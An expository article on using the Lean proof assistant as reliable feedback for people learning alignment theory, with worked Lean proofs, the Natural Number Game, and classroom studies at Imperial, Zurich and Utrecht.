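# Proof assistants such as Lean as feedback for training alignment theorists

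## What a proof assistant checks and what it tells a learner

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and it checks every step of every proof. The earliest, Automath, dates from 1968. *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (Tran Minh, Gonnord and Narboux, 2025) dates the first attempt to teach logic with such software to 1975, in Warsaw. Researchers have since used proof assistants to verify the four-colour theorem and a C compiler. Lean, which is also a programming language, is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most.

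Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Part of it consists of theorems, and the rest of arguments about what to define and which theorems are worth proving. Newcomers have to learn to tell a sound argument from a merely convincing one, but they seldom find out which kind they have written. When the argument is a proof, they can check it with a proof assistant, which takes seconds for a small proof.

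### Why a beginner gets little reliable feedback

In most sciences, an experiment can show that an idea is wrong. Agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is, mostly does without experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and never having thought "I need an experiment now". Altair's reasons are that the powerful agents the theory is about do not exist yet, that building one to test a theory would be far too dangerous, and that current AI models do not show the phenomenon. A commenter on the essay disputes the last reason, arguing that people and today's models are both somewhat agentic, so a theory of agency ought to predict something about them. The commenter may well be right that such tests are possible, but a beginner who works the way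 Altair does still gets no correction from experiments.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains the difficulty by comparing how people evaluate different kinds of research. Much work on AI capabilities can be judged by whether a number went up. Ordinary science, in which Carlsmith includes mathematics, has strong, well-established methods for judging results. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some of alignment, has to be evaluated by "just thinking about it", and Carlsmith considers humanity's record there much weaker. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may differ. They add that many fields can tolerate bad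 judgement because later work exposes the mistake, whereas in alignment an overoptimistic safety assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone found the error. Both works are about AI systems doing the research, but a human novice faces the same tasks and gets just as little correction.

Learners who can't test an idea by experiment usually rely on an experienced colleague instead, and there are too few of them. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, which draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in late 2025, reports that a main bottleneck is the number of senior people able to supervise, since each can take on only so many juniors before mentoring quality drops. MATS's own fellowship has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it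 to each stage?*. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 (MATS, 2026), or roughly eighteen for each place. Theory fellows also wait longer to learn whether an idea worked, because theoretical work typically takes longer than empirical work to produce results, as MATS notes in describing its theory track.

Even the mentor's opinion is a noisy signal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, then estimated how often two of them would prefer the same proposal. The estimate was 53% before any discussion and 68% after the researchers had talked in pairs and the team had kept only high-confidence judgements. It was 77% on the final set of 92 comparisons, for which the team also required a clear gap between the scores. Some of the disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some arose because a researcher had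 misread the proposal the first time. These proposals were for empirical work, with a method and an expected result to argue over, and conceptual arguments are probably no easier to grade.

Misreading matters because a written argument with a missing step can look very much like a complete one. People have long written compelling but false mathematical proofs, and Bowkis and colleagues list such proofs among the errors that AI systems already make.

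### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have long asked whether practice under such conditions teaches anything. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about this, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fireground commanders, who typically thought of one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and then acted on it, usually with success. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt certain about each candidate, even after the training school's statistics showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

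They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that some cues go with some outcomes, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A neonatal intensive care nurse can learn to recognise an infection before a blood test detects it, because sick infants show signs and the nurse soon finds out how each case turned out. A stock trader cannot develop the same kind of skill at picking individual shares, because the price already reflects any public information that would help.

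Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease he had predicted. A student of alignment theory whose readers respond mainly to fluency has a milder version of this problem. The student's essays get more persuasive and readers respond more warmly, but the reasoning may not have improved.

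The student can't rely on feeling sure, either. People's confidence often depends much more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a small sum. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but it is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. About half of the students at universities such as Princeton and Harvard made this error, as did around 90% at some less selective ones. They could all have checked the answer by addition, but they didn't think they needed to.

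Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review that lists mathematicians among the professions with genuine expertise, and clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts among those that perform poorly. Auditors are on both lists, perhaps because they are good with hard data such as accounts receivable and worse with soft data such as signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the normal case. An alignment theorist's work has a similar split. Deriving consequences from a definition is mathematics, and software can correct it. Deciding whether the definition captures what people mean by "agent" or "honest" is a different skill, and being good at derivations may make a theorist more confident about definitions than the evidence warrants.

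### How Lean works

The smallest useful specimen of Lean comes from the programmer Dan Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The text between the colon and the `:=` is the statement, here that 2 equals 2, and the text after `by` is the proof. Other people will cite and rely on the statement. The proof only has to establish the statement, so anyone may swap in a different proof without changing what the theorem claims. The name `two_eq_two` is a label that Lean doesn't check against the statement, so it would accept the same theorem under the name `riemann_hypothesis`.

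`rfl`, short for reflexivity, is a tactic, a command that carries out a step of a proof or sometimes a long routine stretch of one. While the user types, a panel beside the text displays the goal state, which lists the available assumptions and what remains to be proved. The panel shows the goal `2 = 2` before `rfl` and no goal after it. If the statement had been `2 = 3`, `rfl` would have produced an error and the goal would have remained.

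Some tactics are large, complicated programs, but Lean's guarantee does not depend on their being free of bugs. A tactic has to produce a complete formal proof, which a small trusted component, the kernel, checks against the rules of Lean's logic. A faulty tactic therefore normally leads to an error message, not to a false theorem being accepted.

Lean provides the placeholder `sorry` for gaps in a proof. It closes any goal, even `2 = 3`, and Lean flags the theorem with a warning. A student can write `sorry` for a plausible lemma, check whether the main argument works with it, and return to the lemma later. `sorry` uses an axiom named `sorryAx`, which, according to Lean's documentation, can prove anything and should not appear in a finished proof.

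An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and users can add their own, including false ones. Abramov adds the axiom that 2 = 3 and uses it to replace each 2 in `2 + 2 = 6` with a 3. This gives `3 + 3 = 6`, which `rfl` proves. Lean reports no error because the reasoning is correct given the axiom. As *Axioms* in The Lean Language Reference explains, Lean guards against this by tracking which axioms each proof depends on, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. For Abramov's theorem, the list would include the false axiom.

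Almost everyone builds on earlier work rather than starting from bare axioms. Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, contains definitions and theorems that people have reviewed, and anyone who imports it can use them all. Even for a notion as simple as oddness, a search for `Odd` on Loogle, a search tool for Lean, returns 330 entries.

### The product of two odd numbers

An integer is odd if it has the form 2k + 1 for some integer k. The tutorial *Odd & Even* (2024) explains that proving 13 is odd means finding a k that works, which here is 6. Mathematicians call such a number a witness.

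Suppose a student has to prove that the product of any two odd numbers is odd, and writes the following on paper. Let x and y be odd. Then x = 2k + 1 and y = 2k + 1, so

xy = (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1,

which is odd. The algebra is right from beginning to end, the layout is what a textbook would use, and the theorem is true. A tired marker might well tick it. The mistake is the second k. The definition provides some integer for x and some integer for y, and nothing makes them the same integer. By using one letter for both, the student has assumed that x = y, and has proved only that the square of an odd number is odd.

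A correct proof in Lean reads:

```
import Mathlib

theorem odd_times_odd (x y : ℤ) (hx : Odd x) (hy : Odd y) :
    Odd (x * y) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hy
  use 2 * k * m + k + m
  rw [hk, hm]
  ring
```

The statement takes two integers x and y, together with the assumption `hx` that x is odd and the assumption `hy` that y is odd, and claims that x times y is odd. The first `obtain` unpacks `hx` into an integer, which the student names k, and the fact `hk` that x = 2k + 1. The other `obtain` does the same for y, with the name m. At this point the goal state looks like this:

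```
x y k : ℤ
hk : x = 2 * k + 1
m : ℤ
hm : y = 2 * m + 1
⊢ Odd (x * y)
```

Lean shows the two witnesses on separate lines. If a student named both of them k, Lean would still keep two integers and mark the older one with a dagger to distinguish it.

Now the student has to supply a witness for the product, with the command `use`. Suppose it is the answer from the paper proof, 2k² + 2k. The next command, `rw`, replaces x and y by their expressions, and the remaining goal is

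(2k + 1)(2m + 1) = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

The tactic `ring` proves equations that follow from the ordinary rules of algebra. This equation doesn't, so Lean reports an unsolved goal. The left side expands to 4km + 2k + 2m + 1 and the right side to 4k² + 4k + 1, and the difference between them is 2(2k + 1)(m − k). Since 2k + 1 is never zero for an integer k, the two sides are equal exactly when m = k, which the student assumed without noticing.

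The learner can also find the correct witness from the left side. Factoring 2 out of 4km + 2k + 2m turns the left side into 2(2km + k + m) + 1, so the witness is 2km + k + m, and `ring` closes the goal once that is in the `use` line. To check this with 3 and 5, take k = 1 and m = 2. The correct witness is then 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, and 2 · 7 + 1 = 15, which is 3 × 5. The wrong witness is 2 + 2 = 4, which gives 2 · 4 + 1 = 9, or 3 × 3 instead of 3 × 5.

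This comes close to what Kahneman and Klein ask for. The response is immediate, points to a particular equation, and arrives even if the student suspected nothing, whereas in the bat-and-ball problem the student has to think to check the addition. According to the course text *Informality*, the practical advantage of automated checking is that the student doesn't have to wait for a human reviewer.

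A proof that Lean accepts is correct, but the mathematics may still be fine when Lean rejects one. If the student had picked the right witness but forgotten the `rw` line, `ring` would still have failed, because it does not use the facts `hk` and `hm` by itself. Some failures concern only the library. In *Using Odd/Even*, a question on the Lean community's forum, JK (2025) had worked out that a certain number would have to be both even and odd, and had found the library theorem that rules this out, but could not see how to apply it. Tran Minh and colleagues list the need to learn a new formal language, and proof steps that are often too fine-grained, among the usual difficulties for teachers. So a beginner has to learn what each error indicates, and many early errors indicate a problem with syntax.

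Users of Lean also have to find most of the ideas themselves. When Pehan Amarathunge (2023) posted a half-finished script about even numbers on the same forum and asked for a hint, two experienced users, Heather Macbeth and Kevin Buzzard, both asked what the proof was in ordinary mathematics. The goal state shows how far an argument has got, but it did not contain the expression 2km + k + m, which the student had to find by multiplying out the brackets.

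### What "cannot be bluffed" means

Writers can't bluff a proof assistant with style, confidence or reputation, because whether the kernel accepts a proof depends only on the proof, the formal statement, and the definitions and axioms behind it. The kernel rejects the proof with the duplicated k even if a professor wrote it, and accepts a clumsy first attempt if it has the right witness. In Lean's usual editor, a blue double check mark appears beside a theorem that passes. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the mark means that the kernel has accepted a proof of that statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

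The mark still appears when a theorem's own proof is complete but relies on a lemma that contains a `sorry`, which is one reason to run `#print axioms` as well. According to the manual, these simple checks are enough for honest attempts, which include a student's exercises done in good faith. For malicious attempts, where the code may be written to trick the reader or exploit a bug, the manual recommends a tool named comparator. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this class. Someone trustworthy writes a file containing only the statements, the other party submits proofs, and comparator confirms that the statements match exactly, including every definition they use. In its strictest mode, it also runs the proofs through several independently written kernels.

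No setting in any tool checks whether the statement is the intended one. In the odd-numbers example, a student who carries the original confusion into the statement might write a theorem about x times x instead of x times y. The witness 2k² + 2k would then be correct and Lean would accept the proof, even if the student named the theorem `odd_times_odd`. A subtler mistake would be to declare x and y as real numbers. Mathlib's *Even and odd elements in rings* defines oddness for many number systems besides the integers, and every real number is twice some real number plus one, so every real number counts as odd. Lean would accept the theorem, but it would be worthless. Professional work, such as the theorems OpenAI released in 2026, raises the same question of what a passing check certifies.

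The kernel also does not check whether a correct theorem matters. The critic of Altair's essay warns that mathematics has a seductive air of rigour, which is unjustified until someone has shown that the model fits the problem. Another commenter replied that Turing machines and information theory began as this kind of first-principles thinking, and the critic answered that such ideas gained credibility only after scientists had compared them with experiments. Altair writes that the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. A formal proof would not change any of these three positions.

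A passing check also doesn't show who did the thinking. Mathlib already contains the theorem about odd products as `Odd.mul`, so a student who finds it can finish the exercise in one line without encountering a witness. General-purpose tactics can prove whole steps, as `grind` does in the sample proofs on Lean's home page. AI systems can now write entire proofs, and some researchers who study Banach lattices, a part of functional analysis, let them do this and concentrate on learning to read the statements.

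## Imperial College London: first-year students using Lean

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who taught the first-year introduction to proof at Imperial College London, began teaching Lean to undergraduates in September 2017, while he was still learning it himself. Shortly before term, he started a blog and emailed the 250 incoming mathematics students an invitation to Thursday evening meetings, which became the Xena Project. According to its website, the project's goal is to get mathematicians, especially undergraduates, to use software that checks proofs and makes a maths question resemble a level of a computer game. In *Formalising Undergraduate Mathematics*, Buzzard notes that undergraduates were far more receptive to this than staff.

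### The first two years of the Xena project

About 50 students came to the first meeting, but they could do very little in Lean. Buzzard recalls in *Using Lean with undergraduate mathematicians* (2019) that in the days before the meeting he got stuck proving two facts about real numbers, 2² − 3 × 2 + 2 = 0 and 2 ≠ 1. Experienced users told him these were hard and recommended a tactic that nobody had written yet. Expanding (a + b)³ was close to impossible until Mario Carneiro, one of those users, wrote `ring`, the tactic that finishes the proof about odd numbers in a single word.

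By Christmas the group had about eight core members. Students found it very hard to move between natural numbers and integers, which Lean treats as different types, and Buzzard himself found the error messages incomprehensible. Lean responded at once, but beginners who couldn't understand the message didn't know what to correct. Even so, one undergraduate told Buzzard they had learned equivalence relations through Lean.

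In October 2018, 70 people came to the first evening. The new students learned faster than the previous year's because the older ones could help them, but attendance fell again, to around six first-years and some older regulars. Buzzard also wrote Lean proofs live in his lectures. The students apparently liked this, but many "could not make Lean do anything themselves", and some could not install Mathlib. He concluded that too much of the course was too hard in Lean and that he no longer wanted to teach it that way. A few regulars progressed much further, and by January 2019 eight students had contributed to Mathlib. Lean meetings at Imperial have continued, and *London Learning Lean*, a monthly seminar of ten-minute talks, met there in May 2026.

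A university teaching grant of £35,000 paid for student summer projects and for an education researcher, Athina Thoma, to observe the lectures and the Thursday meetings in autumn 2018. Thoma and Paola Iannone of Loughborough University later published two studies of that year's students.

### One level of the Natural Number Game

One of Buzzard's early successes was a blog post that built up the natural numbers, with addition, multiplication and ordering, from almost nothing. Several undergraduates learned the basics of Lean from it. They enjoyed proving facts about numbers from first principles, according to Buzzard's slides for *The Natural Number Game* (2020), so he and Mohammad Pedramfar turned the material into a game. By November 2019 Buzzard was happy enough with it to be planning another about real numbers, according to his *Making Lean web games* (2019). The game runs in a web browser,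 which downloads a complete copy of Lean, so players don't have to install anything. They also don't have to search Mathlib, because they use only a few tactics and the theorems they have already met.

The player starts with the number 0 and a function `succ`, which takes each number to the next one. Two rules describe addition:

- `add_zero`: a + 0 = a
- `add_succ`: a + succ b = succ (a + b)

In the first level of Addition World, the player has to prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. This looks like `add_zero`, but the zero is on the other side. On paper, a student could easily write 0 + n = n + 0 = n and move on. That step uses x + y = y + x, which the player only proves at the end of Addition World, and according to *Addition World*, the text of the level, the proof of that will need 0 + n = n. So the argument on paper is circular. A marker might not object, since everyone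 knows that the order of addition doesn't matter, but Lean rejects the argument because the player has not yet proved that x + y = y + x.

The player has to use induction instead. This means proving the claim for 0, and then proving that if it holds for some number d, it also holds for the next number, succ d. The whole proof takes six moves:

| Goal before the move | Move | Goal after the move |
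| --- | --- | --- |
| `0 + n = n` | `induction n with d hd` | `0 + 0 = 0`, with `0 + succ d = succ d` waiting |
| `0 + 0 = 0` | `rw [add_zero]` | `0 = 0` |
| `0 = 0` | `rfl` | `0 + succ d = succ d` |
| `0 + succ d = succ d` | `rw [add_succ]` | `succ (0 + d) = succ d` |
| `succ (0 + d) = succ d` | `rw [hd]` | `succ d = succ d` |
| `succ d = succ d` | `rfl` | none |

After the first move, Lean displays two goals and works on the top one. When the player reaches the other goal, the full goal state is:

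```
d : ℕ
hd : 0 + d = d
⊢ 0 + succ d = succ d
```

The line `hd` is the induction hypothesis, the assumption that the claim holds for d. Using it straight away with `rw [hd]` fails, though many beginners would want to try. Lean reports that it could not find the pattern, because the goal contains 0 + succ d and the hypothesis is about 0 + d. The player first has to use `add_succ` to move `succ` outside the brackets, which makes 0 + d appear. *Addition World* points out that the two rewrites do not work in the opposite order. *Proving 1+1=2 and other advanced theorems* (2023) gives the same argument in English, with the steps in the same order.

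Ordinarily `rw` tries `rfl` after each rewrite, which would make the final `rfl` unnecessary. Buzzard switched this off for the game because he felt it confused beginners, as he explains in *FAQ*. The same page explains why a proof can work when players expect it to fail. `rfl` alone proves n + 0 = n, because n + 0 is n by definition, but it can't prove 0 + n = n, which is true only because of a theorem. Seeing `rfl` succeed in one case and fail in the other teaches players something about definitions that is hard to see on paper, where both equations look obvious.

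Some players get stuck on induction itself. In June 2024, a newcomer named Jay wrote about this level on the forum where Amarathunge had asked for a hint. Jay had started Lean that day, typed the `induction` command, watched the goal split in two, and read the manual page, which uses the same example, but still didn't understand what had happened. The goal state shows which two cases remain, but not why proving them is enough. The game deliberately hides the principle that explains why, which is a function Lean creates along with the natural numbers.

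### What students said about Lean

Thoma and Iannone's students did not have the game, and beginners had little to read except a manual that Buzzard thought difficult. In *Interactive theorem provers for university mathematics*, Iannone and Thoma (2023) examined what the students thought of Lean. Of the 300 students on the course that autumn, 18 regularly attended the voluntary Thursday workshops, and many more came once or twice. Near the end of term, 99 students completed an anonymous questionnaire. Thoma also interviewed 37 volunteers, including seven of the regular attendees.

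Buzzard had shown Lean proofs in compulsory lectures, but 43 of the 99 respondents said they were not at all familiar with the software, and only eight were moderately or extremely familiar. So most of the questionnaire answers come from people who had watched someone else use Lean. When the researchers asked students why they had not kept going, 49 chose lack of time, 23 chose the difficulty of the language, and 14 did not find it interesting enough. One interviewee, who was falling further behind on the problem sheets, said Lean would have to wait until there was spare time.

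The open answers contained 43 separate complaints about syntax. One student compared using Lean to "talking math in French". Another found the proofs quite straightforward after learning the commands for that lecture, and suggested listing them beforehand. At least eight students saw no connection between writing Lean code and writing a proof on paper, and one would rather have spent the time on maths problems. That student may be right, since an evening spent on commas and command names takes time from mathematics for someone who is already behind on the problem sheets.

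When asked what they found interesting about Lean in the lectures, students made 41 comments about rigour and proof. Several had realised that even obvious facts need proof. One wrote that with Lean you can't fall into "the trap of trying to explain a proof to a person", and that only a watertight argument will do.

The regulars could point to particular mistakes. Luke (a pseudonym) had proved a theorem about greatest common divisors on paper for positive integers. When he proved it in Lean for all integers, he realised that the paper version had assumed more than it needed. Another student, Larry, said he used to treat every prime as odd and now remembered to deal with 2 separately. Like the student who wrote k for two different witnesses, both had relied on an assumption without noticing it. Larry's example is more encouraging because he said he now caught such cases when working on paper.

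Both also had reservations. Larry sometimes lost track of the overall proof in Lean because he just looked at the next goal on the screen, whereas on paper he looked at the whole thing. Luke found that he solved exercises more slowly when he tried to make everything rigorous from the start than when he thought intuitively first, so he came to see rigour as something to add afterwards.

These are students' own impressions, and Iannone and Thoma warn that Buzzard's enthusiasm may have influenced them. Imperial admits only students with the highest school marks, and even there most did not get past the syntax. A course for newcomers to alignment theory would probably lose people the same way if Lean were an optional extra on top of a full workload, although the teaching material is now much better than in 2018.

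### The abundant numbers task

The interviews continued with proofs on paper. Thoma and Iannone (2021) analysed one of these tasks in *Learning about Proof with the Theorem Prover LEAN*. They chose definitions that the students had not met, so that nobody could reproduce a proof from memory. A number n is perfect if its divisors, including n itself, add up to 2n, and abundant if they add up to more than 2n. The students had to decide whether the following statement is true and, if so, prove it: if n is perfect, then kn is abundant for any natural number k.

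The statement is false for k = 1, since n is perfect and not abundant. Any student who noticed this then had to prove the statement for k greater than 1. Let d₁, …, dᵣ be the divisors of n, which add up to 2n. Each of the numbers kd₁, …, kdᵣ divides kn, and together they add up to 2kn. The number 1 also divides kn, and it is not among them because k is greater than 1. The divisors of kn therefore add up to at least 2kn + 1, so kn is abundant.

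If n = 6 and k = 2, the divisors of n are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12. Multiplying each by k gives 2, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 24. The divisors of 12 also include 1 and 3, so they add up to 28, which is more than 24.

Thirty-six students attempted the task, seven of whom regularly attended the Lean workshops. Thoma, Iannone and a pure mathematician who knew nothing about the project's background scored the proofs independently, then settled the doubtful cases together.

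| Score | Lean users | Other students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (complete, valid and well organised) | 3 | 4 |
| 3 (valid, with minor inaccuracies) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 (incomplete or invalid, but good progress) | 0 | 5 |
| 1 (some steps, no progress) | 1 | 16 |
| 0 (no attempt) | 0 | 1 |

Six of the seven Lean users wrote a valid proof, compared with seven of the other 29 students. Thoma and Iannone do not claim that Lean caused the difference, because the Lean users had also spent more hours on mathematics. They were more interested in how the students wrote, and compared proofs with the same score.

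The Lean users took more care with notation. They introduced each symbol before using it, stated which set it belonged to, and mostly wrote in full sentences. One of them, Laura, chose a new letter for the divisors of kn to distinguish them from the divisors of n. Noah, who had not used Lean and scored 1, used the same symbols for the prime factors of n and for its divisors. Lean doesn't allow this, because every name in the goal state refers to one object. Among the valid proofs, those by Lean users and non-users differed mainly in readability. Nataly, who also had not used Lean, wrote a chain of equalities and inequalities with no words between them and still scored 3.

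They were also more likely to split the proof into parts. Leonardo stated a series of lemmas and proved them one at a time, treating k = 1 as a separate case. Laura first proved that 1 is not among the multiples kdᵢ, and then that the divisors of kn add up to more than 2kn. Nathan, who had not used Lean, worked through several numerical examples and then wrote a correct proof that also scored 4, but he did not mark out any intermediate goals. He excluded k = 1 without saying that the statement fails there. A student who tried to prove the original statement in Lean would have had to deal with k = 1 explicitly, because the statement cannot be proved with that case included.

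The one Lean user who failed also has the pseudonym Luke, and is probably the student who said that starting with rigour slowed him down, since both studies draw on the same interviews. He tried to express the sum of the divisors in very formal notation, including the Iverson bracket, which is used in computer science. He could not finish writing the sum and seemed to lose sight of what he was trying to prove. He never tried an example. If he had tried 6 and 12, he might have noticed the extra divisor 1, which is the main idea of the proof. Thoma and Iannone suggest that his concern with language and symbols distracted him, though they are cautious about generalising from one student.

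They are also cautious about the positive results, because there were only seven students and all were self-selected. The workshop regulars did better than their classmates in the final exam but not significantly better in the first test of term, so Thoma and Iannone infer that the regulars were not stronger students when they arrived. That inference is rather weak, because with only 18 regulars a modest difference could easily have gone undetected, and a test score doesn't measure the motivation to attend an optional maths workshop every Thursday evening. The regulars also worked together and had a professor in the room, which may have helped them. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, consider it unclear whether Lean or the extra practice made the difference.

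The findings about notation and structure are more persuasive than the scores because they match what Lean requires of its users. Extra practice of any kind might raise scores, but it seems less likely to make students declare which set every variable belongs to. Tran Minh and colleagues also think it plausible that Lean is linked to better proof writing, and found relatively few other studies of this. *Teaching “Foundations of Mathematics” with the Lean Theorem Prover* (2025) describes a pilot in Zurich that structured its interviews like Imperial's and also relied on volunteers.

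### How much the students understood

Buzzard told the mathematician Andrew Granville that he was unsure how much his undergraduates understood of their Lean proofs. He added that "perhaps they understood other things that are at least as valuable" (Granville, *Accepted Proofs*, 2023).

A player can write a proof that Lean accepts without understanding it, as the level about 0 + n = n shows. After the player types the `induction` command, the rest of the proof uses the facts `add_zero`, `add_succ` and the induction hypothesis `hd`. Whenever a rewrite is needed, exactly one of them works and Lean rejects the others. A player can try them in turn until the goal closes, without asking why the induction hypothesis is legitimate. Teachers at the University of Exeter noticed the same problem. In a talk about their courses, Marasingha (2021) warns that Lean's tactics can be too helpful and that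 one can write a proof without understanding it. The Exeter teachers found it better to teach a topic informally first and in Lean later.

Lean also gives little feedback on the quality of an argument. Gohr and colleagues point out that a proof assistant accepts a needlessly complicated proof as long as it is valid, and that a student with a promising but incomplete idea gets little or no encouragement. Luke's difficulty with the abundant numbers task was at least partly of this kind. He needed someone to tell him to put the notation aside and try n = 6, which an error message would not have done.

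In his remark to Granville, Buzzard did not specify the other valuable things, but the two studies suggest some candidates. Students learned that obvious statements need proofs, and some learned to look for special cases they had forgotten. At Exeter, students began to talk about proofs in terms of goals. A student could acquire all these habits while working on a theorem whose proof they only half understood, and the habits would be useful for theorems that nobody has formalized.

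Larry doubted that Lean had taught him to find errors for himself. He said that computers are better than people at checking, and that the best way to find a mistake is to see where Lean rejects the proof. He thought that using Lean perhaps did not make students better at recognising false proofs, but did make them better at adjusting a proof until it was right. None of the tasks in the Imperial interviews tested whether students could recognise false proofs, because the students worked only on proofs they wrote themselves. Alignment theorists constantly have to find flaws in other people's arguments, which are usually not written in Lean.

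## Zurich: does practice in Lean improve proofs on paper?

Few arguments in alignment theory are written in Lean, so practice in it would help a newcomer most if the habits carried over to work without the software, which teachers call transfer. Mattia Bottoni, Alberto Cattaneo and Elif Saçıkara looked for transfer in a pilot at the University of Zurich, described in *Teaching “Foundations of Mathematics” with the Lean Theorem Prover*. Their Lean students did much better than the rest of the class in a written exam, but Lean may not have been the reason.

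### The pilot

Foundations of Mathematics is a first-semester course on logic, sets, induction and relations. Of its 78 students, 12 showed interest in Lean, seven came to the sessions and five stayed. The researchers learned Lean by turning the course's content into seven Lean exercise sheets. They held ten of the 11 planned weekly 45-minute sessions. Each session introduced the tactics and theorems that students needed for the course's homework. The researchers switched off GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests the next line of code, because it made some exercises too easy.

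Afterwards the researchers interviewed the five Lean students and four classmates, who each worked through four proofs on paper. They scored the proofs on six criteria from Thoma and Iannone's study at Imperial, giving each question up to 12 points. They also compared the final exam scores of the whole class.

| | Lean students | Other students | p (t-test) | p (Mann-Whitney) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
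| First homework sheet, mean out of 20 | 18.7 | 18.2 | | |
| Interview, mean out of 48 | 28.8 (5 students) | 24 (4 students) | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Final exam, mean out of 60 | 46 (5 students) | 34.92 (52 students) | 0.006 | 0.04 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ. The exam difference is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the interview difference is not.

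The t-test divides the difference between the means by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. For the exam, the variances were 32.5 and 181.17, so

t = (46 − 34.92) / √(32.5/5 + 181.17/52) = 3.51.

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. Pairing each of the 5 Lean students with each of the 52 others gives 260 pairs, and the Lean student did better in about 78% of them, counting a tie as half.

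The t-test result depends heavily on how close together the five Lean scores happened to be. The researchers reasonably didn't assume that the groups had equal variances, but five scores give only a rough estimate of a variance. With that assumption, the p-value would be between 0.07 and 0.08.

The largest gap in the interviews was on the second question, a proof that a(b + c) = ab + ac for natural numbers. The Lean students averaged 8 points and the others 4.5. The Lean students had used the Natural Number Game, in which players prove the same law, so their higher scores may reflect practice on this problem rather than a general improvement. On the question about unions and intersections, which the sessions had barely covered, the others averaged slightly more, 7.75 to 7.6.

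The third question led to a mistake much like the reused k in the proof about odd numbers. Students had to show, among other things, that congruence modulo 3 is symmetric: if a − b is a multiple of 3, then so is b − a. If a − b = 3k, then b − a = 3(−k), so the witness changes from k to −k. Laurin (a pseudonym, like all the names in the study) had attended the Lean sessions and Niculin had not, but both needed help to see that the two integers were different. Laurin could not have finished the proof in Lean with k as the second witness, but attending the sessions did not prevent the mistake on paper. Laurin never used Lean outside the sessions, and Bottoni and colleagues report that students who practised more at home made fewer mistakes of this kind.

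### Other explanations for the exam result

The Lean students were volunteers who kept coming during a stressful first semester. Most of those who dropped out said they had no time. The researchers used scores on the first homework sheet to check that the Lean students had not been stronger from the start. But both groups averaged over 18 out of 20, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

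The two comparisons also cover different people. The exam average includes 52 of the other students, but the homework averages include only about 35, because the researchers left out those who had not handed in the sheets. Students who skip homework probably do worse in exams, which would lower the other students' exam average but not their homework averages.

The Lean students also got more teaching. Attendance was about 80%, so a typical participant spent roughly six extra hours working on the course's homework material with a tutor in a group of five. Six hours of ordinary tutoring might have raised their exam scores just as much.

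One participant, Ladina, already had a degree in informatics and experience with Lean, received extra individual meetings, and had the highest interview total, 39 out of 48. Without Ladina, the Lean group's interview average falls from 28.8 to 26.25, which removes about half the gap. The exam gap depends less on Ladina. The five Lean students' exam scores had a mean of 46 and a variance of 32.5, so no score could be above about 56. Even if Ladina scored highest, the other four averaged at least 43.

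The interview scores are also less reliable because the Lean students knew the interviewer from the sessions, and the other students seemed more nervous. The researchers sometimes relaxed the scoring criteria when a student had written a definition wrongly but seemed to understand it. They consider the interview sample too small for significant conclusions, and the same caution should apply to the exam.

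### What a fair comparison would need

A randomized study would recruit volunteers first and then choose at random who learns Lean, so that both groups consist of people keen enough to sign up. The others would spend the same number of hours with the same tutors, proving the same theorems on paper. They would need feedback too, since otherwise the study would mostly measure the value of getting any feedback at all. A third group could get comments from a person within minutes, which would help separate the benefit of fast feedback from the benefit of formal language.

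All the volunteers would take a pretest hard enough to spread out their scores. At the end they would write proofs on paper about unfamiliar definitions and look for errors in other people's proofs. The markers should not know who had used Lean, although the style of a proof may reveal it. The researchers would have to count dropouts in their original group, because otherwise the Lean group would again consist only of those who persisted.

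The study would also have to be much larger. The exam scores of the other Zurich students had a standard deviation of about 13.5 points. Researchers would need about 64 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of half that size, nearly 7 points out of 60. That is 128 volunteers, while the whole Zurich course had 78 students.

### A control group at Utrecht

A study at Utrecht University comes closer to this, though without random assignment. *The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (Otte, Bos and colleagues, 2026) covers a first-year course with 199 students in seven groups. Two of the teachers offered exercises in Waterproof, in which students write proofs in a restricted form of English, with sentences such as "Choose y := 14". The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks each sentence.

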